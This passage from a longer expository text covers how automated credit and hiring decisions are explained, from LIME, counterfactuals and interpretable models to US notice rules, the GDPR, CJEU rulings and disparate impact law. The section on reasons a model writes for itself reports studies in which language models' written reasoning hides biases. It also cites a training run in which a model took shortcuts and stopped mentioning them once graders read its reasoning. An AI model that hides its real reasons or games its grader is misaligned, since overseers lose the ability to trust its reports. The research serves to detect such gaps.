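LIME, the method that exposed the snow in the wolf photographs, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies that closely resemble her count for more, so the explanation she gets depends on how the lender defines similarity. In the example of the new job and the credit limit, only four kinds of applicant are possible. If all four count equally, LIME attributes 5 points to each feature, as the Shapley formula does. If the applicant with neither problem counts for almost nothing, because she is the least similar, the figure for each feature approaches 10 points. The total then approaches 20, twice the actual penalty, but this is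 better advice because fixing either problem does recover the full 10 points.

### The nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in a person's features that would have changed the decision, as in "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved." Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed it as a way to explain decisions without disclosing the model. If $x$ is the applicant, $f$ the model and $c$ the cutoff, the method searches for

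$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \geq c$$

where $d$ measures how far the altered applicant $x'$ is from the real one.

For the applicant with a new job and a nearly full credit card, the search finds that either an established job or a lower balance alone would bring her score to 103. If the two changes count as equally large, there is no single smallest change, and the lender has to choose one to mention or mention both. These answers are still more useful to her than two attributions of −5, because each describes a change that would have reversed the decision.

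The hard part is measuring distance when one feature is in dollars and another in years. Most researchers divide each change by how much that feature typically varies in the training data:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. Barocas and colleagues object that using it makes the advice depend on who else is in the lender's records. In their example, one lender's data might make 5,000 dollars of income equivalent to a year in a job, while a competitor's data makes it 10,000 dollars. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either 8,000 dollars more or one more year. At the first lender, the extra income is a distance of 1.6 and the extra year a distance of 1, so the advice is to wait. At the competitor, the income is a distance of only 0.8, so the advice is to earn more.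 Neither calculation includes the applicant's chances of getting a raise.

Counterfactuals and principal reasons also serve different purposes. Principal reasons, at least under the methods in the guidance, identify the applicant's worst deficiencies, while a counterfactual identifies whatever would be easiest to fix. If a bankruptcy lowered her score by 50 points and she could make them up elsewhere, the counterfactual might omit the bankruptcy. Barocas and colleagues worry most about characteristics that people can't change. If a rejection depended largely on race, a method that looks for easy changes would direct attention to something else and leave the applicant believing that the outcome had been under her control.

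### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues call principal reasons and counterfactuals feature-highlighting explanations, because both point to a few features and leave out the rest. They find four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations are useful.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who needs a higher income might find a better-paid job, but the move resets her length of employment, and the lender could refuse her again for that. If she waits for a raise instead, she may need a smaller increase than the one given in the explanation, because she will have been in the job longer.

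The distance calculation also relies on the assumption that the training data can show which changes are comparable. A more sensible scale would measure how much money, time and effort a change would take for the applicant. But those amounts vary from person to person, and the lender does not know them.

Explanations also don't account for the rest of people's lives. Someone who stays in a job to build up a longer record may give up better health insurance elsewhere. And an applicant who follows advice to earn more and borrow less might change careers to do it, because nobody told her that length of employment counted.

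Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, that more of a favorable trait never hurts an applicant, and that the only answers are yes and no. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so a person could make every change listed in the explanation and find that the rule had changed. Wachter and colleagues argue that the lender should then have to honor the original explanation as a promise. A model might also favor people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant trying to build up experience could stay too long. And lenders set interest rates, so advice on qualifying for an expensive loan is of little use to a careful borrower who wants only a cheap one.

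Some of these problems have fairly easy solutions. A lender can require its model never to reverse direction, and it can tell applicants what not to change. Tailoring the advice is harder, because the lender would probably have to learn about applicants' health, families and plans, which few people would want it to know. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since the lender would have to invade people's privacy to help them make their own choices.

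The lender could instead offer several options and let the applicant pick. But each additional option reveals more of the model, and lenders like these methods partly because they keep the model secret. A lender that offers only one option can choose it to serve its own interests, for example by describing how to get the interest rate that earns the lender the most. Unlike a lawyer, a lender has no duty to act in the applicant's best interest.

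Notices still help many applicants, who know how to pay down a card balance once they hear that it is too high. The objections are most serious for complex models, where several true explanations are available and the applicant sees only the one the lender chose.

### Disagreement and manipulation

Explanation methods often give conflicting results in practice as well as in small examples. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. In a 2022 study, they compared popular methods on several datasets and found that the methods frequently differed on which features mattered most. The data scientists they consulted had no principled way to resolve these conflicts and used rules of thumb, such as trusting a favorite method. A lender that has to send a notice could therefore choose whichever list of reasons it prefers.

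A dishonest lender could go further and design a model to fool the explanation methods. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on altered applicants, many of whom look nothing like real people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to build models that hid how they made decisions. Each model first checked whether an application looked real. It used a sensitive feature such as race to decide the ones that did, and something harmless to decide the rest. Because the explanation methods mostly tested the harmless behavior, the sensitive feature often did not appear as the main reason. The tests used data on criminal defendants and German borrowers, among others. In 2021 Slack and others showed that counterfactuals can be manipulated too.

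These demonstrations show that this is possible, but not that any lender has done it. An auditor with access to the whole system could look for the check that separates real applicants from artificial ones, but an applicant who has only the notice could not.

Explanation tools have done better in more ordinary tests on credit models. In 2022, FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, and researchers at Stanford published a study of open-source explanation methods and products from seven companies. Some of these tools reliably identified features that had influenced a model's rejections, even when the model was complex. But quality varied, and no tool was best for every purpose. A lender may well be able to find accurate reasons for a complex model's decisions, but it cannot assume that the software it has bought will find them.

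### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB, which took over responsibility for Regulation B in 2011, issued two circulars on this subject. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency concluded that lenders still owe specific reasons even if their models are too complex for them to identify any, so a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a note, the agency warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

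In its 2023 circular on the sample form, the CFPB said that lenders may not rely on the form's checklist if the reasons on it do not accurately and specifically describe what happened (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023). If the German furniture shop had been a US lender, it could not have turned somebody down for a typing error in an email address and then ticked "limited credit experience" as the closest match.

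The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it was cutting back its enforcement and would now issue guidance only where necessary and where this would reduce the burden on companies. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while it reviewed the documents. The same notice withdrew a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, the subject of the Eightfold case.

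The duty to give reasons did not come from the circulars, so it survives them. NCLC (2025), the National Consumer Law Center, points out that the statutes, the regulations and their official interpretations are unchanged, and that the CFPB did not criticize the content of any particular circular. NCLC writes for lawyers who represent consumers, and it has an interest in reading the withdrawal narrowly. But on this point the texts support it. The rule that lenders must give the actual reasons is in the official interpretations, and so is the rule against ticking the closest box. The 2022 circular mostly quoted these and applied them to new technology. (In 2026 the CFPB also cut back fair lending rules, including those on disparate impact, a change that Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* mentions, but that is a separate matter from notices.)

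The larger change is in enforcement. The CFPB, which wrote the circulars, said it would not prioritize action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, although other federal agencies and the states can still enforce many of the same laws. A lender that cannot explain its model therefore has the same duty as before but less reason to fear action by the CFPB.

Some states are adding their own requirements. According to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, Colorado will require banks from January 1, 2027, to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. This should make errors easier to find than a notice listing four reasons would. But a list of 2,000 facts would not by itself tell an applicant which ones had affected the decision.

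### Reasons that a model writes for itself

A language model can write reasons for its own decisions without Shapley values or a search for counterfactuals. A lender could ask one to assess an application and explain the result, then paste the explanation into the notice. But Regulation B requires the actual reasons, and a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its answer. In some studies, self-explanations helped people predict a model's behavior, but this does not establish that the stated reasons were the actual ones, because a false reason can still lead to correct predictions.

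In a 2025 study, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found such a gap in hiring when they had several leading language models assess job candidates. When the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company and a requirement to accept only the top 10 percent, the share of candidates the models would interview differed by race and gender by up to 12 percent, favoring Black and female candidates. The models could infer race from clues as slight as a candidate's college, and nothing in their written reasoning revealed the bias.

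Those researchers knew which biases to look for. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tried to find unknown ones in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which covers hiring, loan approval and university admissions. They had a language model suggest facts that might affect a decision, created versions of each application with and without each fact, and checked whether the models being tested changed their decisions. They counted a bias only if the tested models' written reasoning did not cite the fact as a justification. They found that fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing, as well as gender and race, could affect decisions without being cited as reasons.

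Training can widen the gap. A model may learn shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly, and if the grader also sees its written reasoning, it may learn to stop mentioning them. Google analyzed a small training run of this kind in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

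In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions in the first run. That first run was not part of any production model, and Google was not testing credit decisions. Still, a lender could easily create the same problem. If it penalized a model for citing an applicant's neighborhood, the model might learn to leave the neighborhood out of its reasons while still using it.

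Before sending a notice, a lender could test the stated reasons by changing the fact behind each one in the application and running the model again. If the notice cites a short time in the job, and the model still rejects the same applicant with ten years in the job, that reason is at least suspect. It could still be genuine if another problem was enough for a refusal on its own. The test is much less useful for finding reasons that the notice left out, because someone first has to think of changing the right fact, and few people would think of the applicant's web browser.

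## Explaining the logic of a system

A US adverse action notice gives a rejected applicant a few facts from her own file. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since May 2018, also entitles people to information about the rules that make such facts matter. Selbst and Barocas call this a logic-based explanation because it describes how a system decides cases in general.

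In Taylor's example, a loan applicant scored 69 and needed 70. If the lender explained its logic, he would learn that it gave points for eight facts, how many points each was worth, and that he had missed by one point. He could then see that a slight improvement anywhere would have got him the loan.

### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which restricted automated assessments of people's behavior in court decisions.

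Companies may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score without reading it, because official guidelines from 2017 require more than a "token review".

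Articles 13 to 15 contain the duty to explain. Article 13 applies when a company collects data directly from a person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks what data it holds about her. All three require the company to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Selbst and Barocas think this wording directly addresses inscrutability, since a company has to make its rules understandable and not just disclose them. It does much less to address nonintuitiveness, because a lender could fully describe its rule about applying before noon without giving any reason for it.

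### The dispute over a right to explanation

The phrase "right to explanation" does not appear in the GDPR. The closest text, recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining why it made a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company collects or obtains data, usually before any decision exists, so they can only require an explanation of how the system works. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and colleagues thought they should mean the same thing there. They also noted that the lawmakers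 had put the explanation of individual decisions in the recital and left it out of Article 22.

Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least enable her to exercise her rights. They also doubted that explaining a system could be kept separate from explaining a particular decision. A model always gives the same output for the same input, so someone who knows its rules and her own data can work out why she got her result. She could do this with a scorecard, but nobody could do it with an inscrutable model, and a general summary of that model would not explain any particular decision.

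Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale questioned whether a right to explanation under the GDPR would be worth much even if it existed, because few people have the time or expertise to pursue an explanation. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as the assessments companies must carry out before risky uses of data.

Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave instead derived the right to an explanation from Article 22, which lets people contest a decision, arguing that nobody can properly contest a decision they do not understand. The EU's highest court eventually adopted much the same reasoning.

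### SCHUFA and the missing decision maker

A German lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which facts it had used or how it weighed them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

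If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her an explanation. The bureau would have been exempt because it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

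The CJEU also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so companies must comply even if nobody complains. But the ruling applies only where the score largely determines the outcome. The CJEU left the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid exception for SCHUFA, as the law firm Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) notes, and did not specify what a proper explanation would contain.

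### A ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU addressed that question on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, even though the assessment it had given the phone company led to her rejection.

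An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided the central question against Wachter and colleagues, recognizing "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The judges reasoned, citing recital 71 in support, that people could not effectively contest a decision without first understanding the reasons for it.

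The judges did not adopt the expert's list, however. They held that the GDPR requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Nor can the company excuse itself by saying that the system is too complex. The court's distinction between disclosing a model and explaining it is close to what Selbst and Barocas had argued about inscrutability.

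Another part of the ruling fits Selbst and Barocas's account less well. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, though they denied that the law required any explanation of individual decisions. Selbst and Barocas had predicted that methods for explaining single outcomes were unlikely to satisfy the GDPR, because people cannot safely apply such an explanation to other cases. If national courts follow the judges' suggestion, a company could meet its duty to explain its logic without describing most of its rules.

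The CJEU also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This procedure also helps with accuracy, because an official who sees the underlying calculation can check the explanation against it. CK could not tell that the explanation she had received was inconsistent with the real assessment. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide an explanation that met the CJEU's standard, Rijo reports.

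### The German ruling of October 2026

Four people who had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023 wanted to know more about how it calculated their scores. The letters listed their stored data, the scores sent to companies in the past year, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history. A court in Dresden ruled largely in their favor in 2025.

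On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set those judgments aside and sent the cases back. SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals, but the written reasons are less favorable to it, according to Rijo's *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026). If a score really determined whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighted those ratings. It can't refuse just by calling its method a business secret. The Dresden court must now examine the scores one by one.

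The judges also doubted that the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only to inform consumers. No lender uses that score to make decisions, so it may not count as a decision.

People turned down by a bank rarely know what happened inside it. The Federal Court of Justice made it easier to prove that a score caused the refusal. Courts will presume that it did if a company refuses a contract shortly after receiving a score from SCHUFA. The lawyer Beata Hubrig compares this to lightning and thunder in the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (roughly "transparency only once it hurts", 2026).

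Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can get a full explanation only after a score has harmed them. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year has no general right to learn now how SCHUFA weighs her data. Vredenburgh's argument, covered earlier in the discussion of intuition, supports this objection, because people need to know rules in advance to plan around them. The limit has some basis in the GDPR, which ties the duty to explain to automated decisions with significant effects. But the GDPR requires the information "at least in those cases", which leaves room to require it in others.

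The dispute partly concerns an old system. SCHUFA began moving to a new score with twelve criteria in spring 2026, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on November 20. The ruling still matters for other companies because it interprets the GDPR and isn't limited to one bureau's formula.

### The Uber fine

The largest of these cases was mainly about a ban on fully automated decisions rather than a bad explanation. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros after 171 French drivers complained about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and permanently deactivated some whose reviews stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban and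 had not told drivers enough about the decisions. Uber has ended the practices but appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

Drivers could easily understand a rule that deactivates those with persistently low ratings. A better description of the rule would not have made the decisions lawful if no exception applied, so the GDPR does more than require disclosure. Still, Article 22 mainly controls whether a human takes part, and a human could apply the same rule without asking whether customer reviews are a fair reason to end someone's income.

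### The AI Act and the pending changes

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds another right. It covers decisions that a company or agency bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A person who is significantly affected by such a decision and believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

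Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a lender could owe an explanation even if a loan officer made the final choice. But the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the duty falls on whoever uses the system. A bank that buys scores from a bureau may therefore face the problem from the SCHUFA case, having to explain an output that someone else produced. To reduce this problem, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give their customers information that helps them interpret the output.

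Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave the amendment final approval in June, as EUbusiness reports in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The requirements for credit and hiring systems now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

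It is less certain whether Article 86 was postponed. It is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so one could argue that it took effect in August 2026 as planned. But it protects people only against high-risk systems, and the European Commission's proposal also postponed the rules that define that category. A rejected applicant can rely on Article 86 with confidence only from December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

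The EU has not yet amended Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Act amendments (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The proposal would rewrite the prohibition as a list of permitted cases. It would also let a company claim that a contract requires an automated decision even if a person could have made it. National governments agreed on their negotiating position only on October 21, 2026, and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has gone further. Since February 5, 2026, it has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve especially sensitive data.

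### Building a model that can be described

A company that must explain its logic can keep its model simple from the start. Selbst and Barocas describe several ways to do this, and lenders have used some of them for decades.

The easiest way to make a model explainable is to use few features. Another is to choose a kind of model that people find easy to read, such as a decision tree, and limit its size. A tree with ten yes/no questions in a row can end in 1,024 places, called leaves, which is far too many for an applicant to study. In the earlier example, a lender's model estimated the risk of default at 5 or 6 percent for people well below their credit limit, depending on whether their job was new, and at 15 or 24 percent for people close to it. A tree needs four leaves to reproduce these estimates exactly. If the lender allows only three, and the groups are equally large, the tree can merge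 the first two groups and give both 5.5 percent, which changes their estimates by only half a percentage point.

Regularization makes simplicity part of the search for a rule. A common version, the lasso, chooses the weights $b_j$ that minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of complexity. A feature keeps its place only if it improves the predictions by enough to justify its weight. For a linear model with uncorrelated features on the same scale, the lasso moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount and stops when it gets there. If that amount is 2, weights of 9, −4, 1.5 and 0.6 become 7, −2, 0 and 0, so two of the four features drop out. This can make the model more accurate too, because weak relationships are often accidents of the training data that will not recur among new applicants.

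A lender can also impose monotonicity, so that the score never changes direction as a feature increases. Taylor's residence table gave 39, 30 and 27 points for the first three ranges. If each range had the same number of borrowers, and the later ranges were worth at least 32 points, the closest table whose points never fall would give all three ranges 32. The applicant with 61 other points would then score 93 from the day she moved in. She would no longer lose her eligibility by staying put, but she would also no longer get credit in her first six months. If newcomers really were better risks, the lender would have given up some accuracy for a rule that is easier to explain.

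Caruana and colleagues used a more flexible design for their pneumonia model. A generalized additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{death})}{P(\text{survival})} = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each $f$ can be nonlinear, and a doctor can read its graph without considering the others. Caruana and colleagues also added a limited number of terms for pairs of features, which they could show as colored maps. A person can inspect the resulting model one term at a time, though they can't simulate all of it in their head. The additive model showed the same asthma pattern that a rule-learning system had found in the 1990s.

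### Describing a complex model with a simple one

The alternative is to build a complex model and then fit a simple one, called a surrogate, to its outputs. The surrogate can sometimes capture a pattern that a simple method would not have found alone.

Suppose city residents with a car and country residents without one each have an 8 percent risk of default, and everyone else has a 4 percent risk. If the four groups are equally large, the average risk is 6 percent for both city and country residents, and also for people with and without cars. The usual method for building a decision tree picks the single most useful question at each step and never revises earlier choices. Neither where people live nor whether they have a car helps predict default on its own, so the method may miss the pattern. A more complex model might find it. An analyst could then enter one invented person of each type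 into that model and use the four predictions to draw a tree with just two levels of questions.

The tree is an exact account of the lender's rules if the lender discards the complex model and uses the tree to make decisions. If the lender keeps the complex model and only shows applicants the tree, the explanation is an approximation. If the tree agreed with the complex model for 90 percent of 100,000 applicants, 10,000 people would get an explanation that does not match their decision. It would be hard to call that a description of the principles the lender "actually applied", as the CJEU requires.

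Selbst and Barocas add that the surrogate may itself need too many branches to be readable. They also discuss interactive tools, such as Credit Karma's simulator, which shows how opening a card or taking out a loan would affect someone's credit score. These tools can give people a good sense of how a simple model works. With a complex model, people may try a few changes and come away reassured but mistaken, believing that a handful of features have steady, separate effects when the effects depend on one another.

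### Does a describable model predict worse?

Selbst and Barocas report the conventional view that simple models are less accurate, but note that it does not rest on rigorous studies. Cynthia Rudin attacked this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the features are meaningful and well organized. She concluded that a company should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

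Rudin's example was a rule for predicting whether defendants in Broward County would be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS.

She also had a general reason to expect such rules to exist. Many quite different models usually fit the same noisy data almost equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. A simple model is therefore worth looking for, though the search may fail.

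The statistician Leo Breiman had argued in 2001 that there was a trade-off, comparing single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The table lists three of his results alongside those of the pneumonia study and a 2018 study of the Broward County records by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. The pneumonia figures are AUCs, and the others are the share of cases predicted correctly.

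| Task | Simpler model | More complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 82.9% (one tree) | 93.8% (random forest) |
| Recognizing letters | 87.6% (one tree) | 96.6% (random forest) |
| Detecting diabetes | 74.7% (one tree) | 75.8% (random forest) |
| Predicting death from pneumonia | 85.8% (additive model with some pairs) | 84.9% (boosted trees) |
| Predicting a new arrest | 66.8% (logistic regression, two features) | 65.2% (nonlinear model, seven features) |

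The simple models did much worse at recognizing characters but about as well at predicting illness, death or arrest. One likely reason is that the last three tasks use features that people chose for their relevance, while a single pixel or measurement of a letter means little without the others. Human behavior is also hard to predict from a short record, so a complex model may have few more patterns to find. Breiman's comparison probably exaggerates the trade-off, because a single decision tree is a fairly weak example of a simple model.

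Later benchmarks have given mixed results on whether interpretable models are less accurate. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for such data.

But complex models have improved too. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a large neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets. On real datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of strong existing methods that had been tuned for four hours. The two studies did not test the same models, so the first does not show that additive models can perform as well as TabPFN.

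Evidence from lending is also mixed on whether interpretable models predict less accurately. Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets in 2015 and found that several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression. But in a 2018 competition run by FICO, Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model of home-equity borrowers and reported that it predicted about as well as the black boxes they had tried.

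Even a small gain can matter to a large lender. If a complex model prevented 100 defaults of 5,000 euros each, it would save 500,000 euros. Rudin's claim seems right often enough that a lender should have to try a simple model before saying it needs a complex one. The claim is much less convincing for a system that reads whole résumés, since nobody has chosen a short list of meaningful features for a simple model to use.

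### Why these rules?

Rudin's three-line rule is very easy to describe, but a 19-year-old man with no record could understand it and still ask why his age and sex should count against him. Simplicity also doesn't make strange features sensible. Selbst and Barocas point out that in related work on predicting crime, Rudin and colleagues used only features that already had an intuitive connection to the outcome.

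Selbst and Barocas conclude that the laws and techniques they examined describe how a model operates but cannot address "why decisions happen to be made that way". German law at the time of OQ's case went slightly further. A company could use a score only if a recognized statistical method showed that the data behind it were relevant, and it could not base the score on address data alone. The relevance test requires only evidence that a feature is predictive, so a person's choice of web browser could pass it. The address rule, however, prohibits a score based only on address data even if those data predict well.

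The Vienna court's expert expected the bureau to disclose the facts it had used about CK, including her date of birth, address and sex. With a perfect explanation, she would know how much each had affected her score and what change would have got her the phone contract. She would still not know why the bureau had decided to use her address, whether it had tried to predict payment without it, or why a score of that kind should decide who can have a ten-euro phone plan.

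## Anti-discrimination law

CK could find out how her address affected her score, but not why the credit bureau had chosen to use it. A US court can sometimes make a lender or employer explain why it chose a rule, if the rule disadvantages a protected group more than others. The court then has to decide whether the rule is justified, which is difficult when nobody can say why it works.

### What a notice can expose

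Congress expected the duty to give reasons to discourage creditors from discriminating, as a Senate report explained in 1976. Selbst and Barocas think this works only against the crudest disparate treatment. A lender that refuses people because they are Black has to admit it in the notice or lie. But a lender with the same aim could base its refusals on a feature it knows is a proxy for race, and cite that feature truthfully. For example, in a town where most Black families arrived recently, the lender could refuse applicants because of their "length of residence". That reason would be accurate, and Regulation B does not require the lender to explain why it counts.

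A notice is even less useful for detecting disparate impact, which is a difference between groups. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants. The 400 rejected white applicants and 700 rejected Black applicants each get a letter about their own file. Nobody can tell from one letter that the lender approved white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants. The lender may not know either, because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as mortgages.

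An applicant who somehow obtained those figures would still need more than a list of reasons. In an intentional discrimination case, she has to show that the real reason was a forbidden one. Selbst and Barocas point out that in a disparate impact case, it also matters why the lender set up its system the way it did.

### A disparate impact case step by step

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. Black people were far less likely than white people to meet these requirements, and white employees hired before the requirements existed did well without meeting them. The Supreme Court ruled for the Black workers without proof that the company meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

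A hypothetical example shows how a case over the browser rule proceeds. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply for a job, and the employer considers only those who installed their own browser. Sixty percent of the white applicants did so, compared with 40 percent of the Black applicants.

The plaintiff begins by showing an unequal effect. The rule lets through 300 white and 200 Black applicants, so the Black pass rate is two-thirds of the white rate. Federal guidelines treat anything below four-fifths as a warning sign. She can show this without understanding the rule. Title VII normally requires her to name the particular practice that caused the gap, but she can challenge the whole process if its parts cannot be separated. That helps her against a model whose features all interact.

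The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Its evidence is the undisputed finding that people who installed a browser stayed 15 percent longer. The court has to decide whether a correlation that nobody can explain meets that standard.

If the court accepts that defense, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap but that the employer refuses to adopt. She can't suggest one if she has no idea what browser choice is a sign of. If she knew it was a sign of initiative, for example, she could suggest testing applicants for initiative directly.

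Nonintuitive features therefore cause trouble mainly in the later stages of a case. Credit cases have followed the same steps, with repayment instead of job performance.

### A valid model with strange features

Courts have described business necessity in several ways, often by saying that an employment test must have a "manifest relationship" to the job. Selbst and Barocas observe that this requirement could apply to the model as a whole or to each of its features, and that the two readings give different results.

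A model is manifestly related to the job if its target variable is manifestly related to the job and its predictions are statistically valid. An employer that wants to retain staff could predict whether each applicant will stay for a year and confirm the predictions on later recruits. The model would meet this standard even if it used only applicants' browsers, email providers and typing errors, none of which has any obvious connection to the work. It would fail if every feature also had to be manifestly related to the job.

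Official guidance supports both readings. The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection accept three kinds of evidence for a test. An employer can show that test results have a statistically significant correlation with job performance, a standard that a model full of strange features could meet. The employer can also show that the test samples the work itself, such as typing for a typist, or that it measures a characteristic important for the job.

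In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that a variable in a credit score needs no further scrutiny if it predicts repayment and "has an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness". A 2017 Federal Reserve bulletin also recommended that variables have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. Selbst and Barocas think people ask for such a connection because a purely statistical test does not satisfy them, and an intuitive link gives them another basis for judging the model.

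The two readings would give different results for the German furniture shop's model. The model predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau's score did, so as a whole it was related to repayment. A typing error in an email address was also statistically related to default, but few people would call that relationship understandable.

### The favorite song

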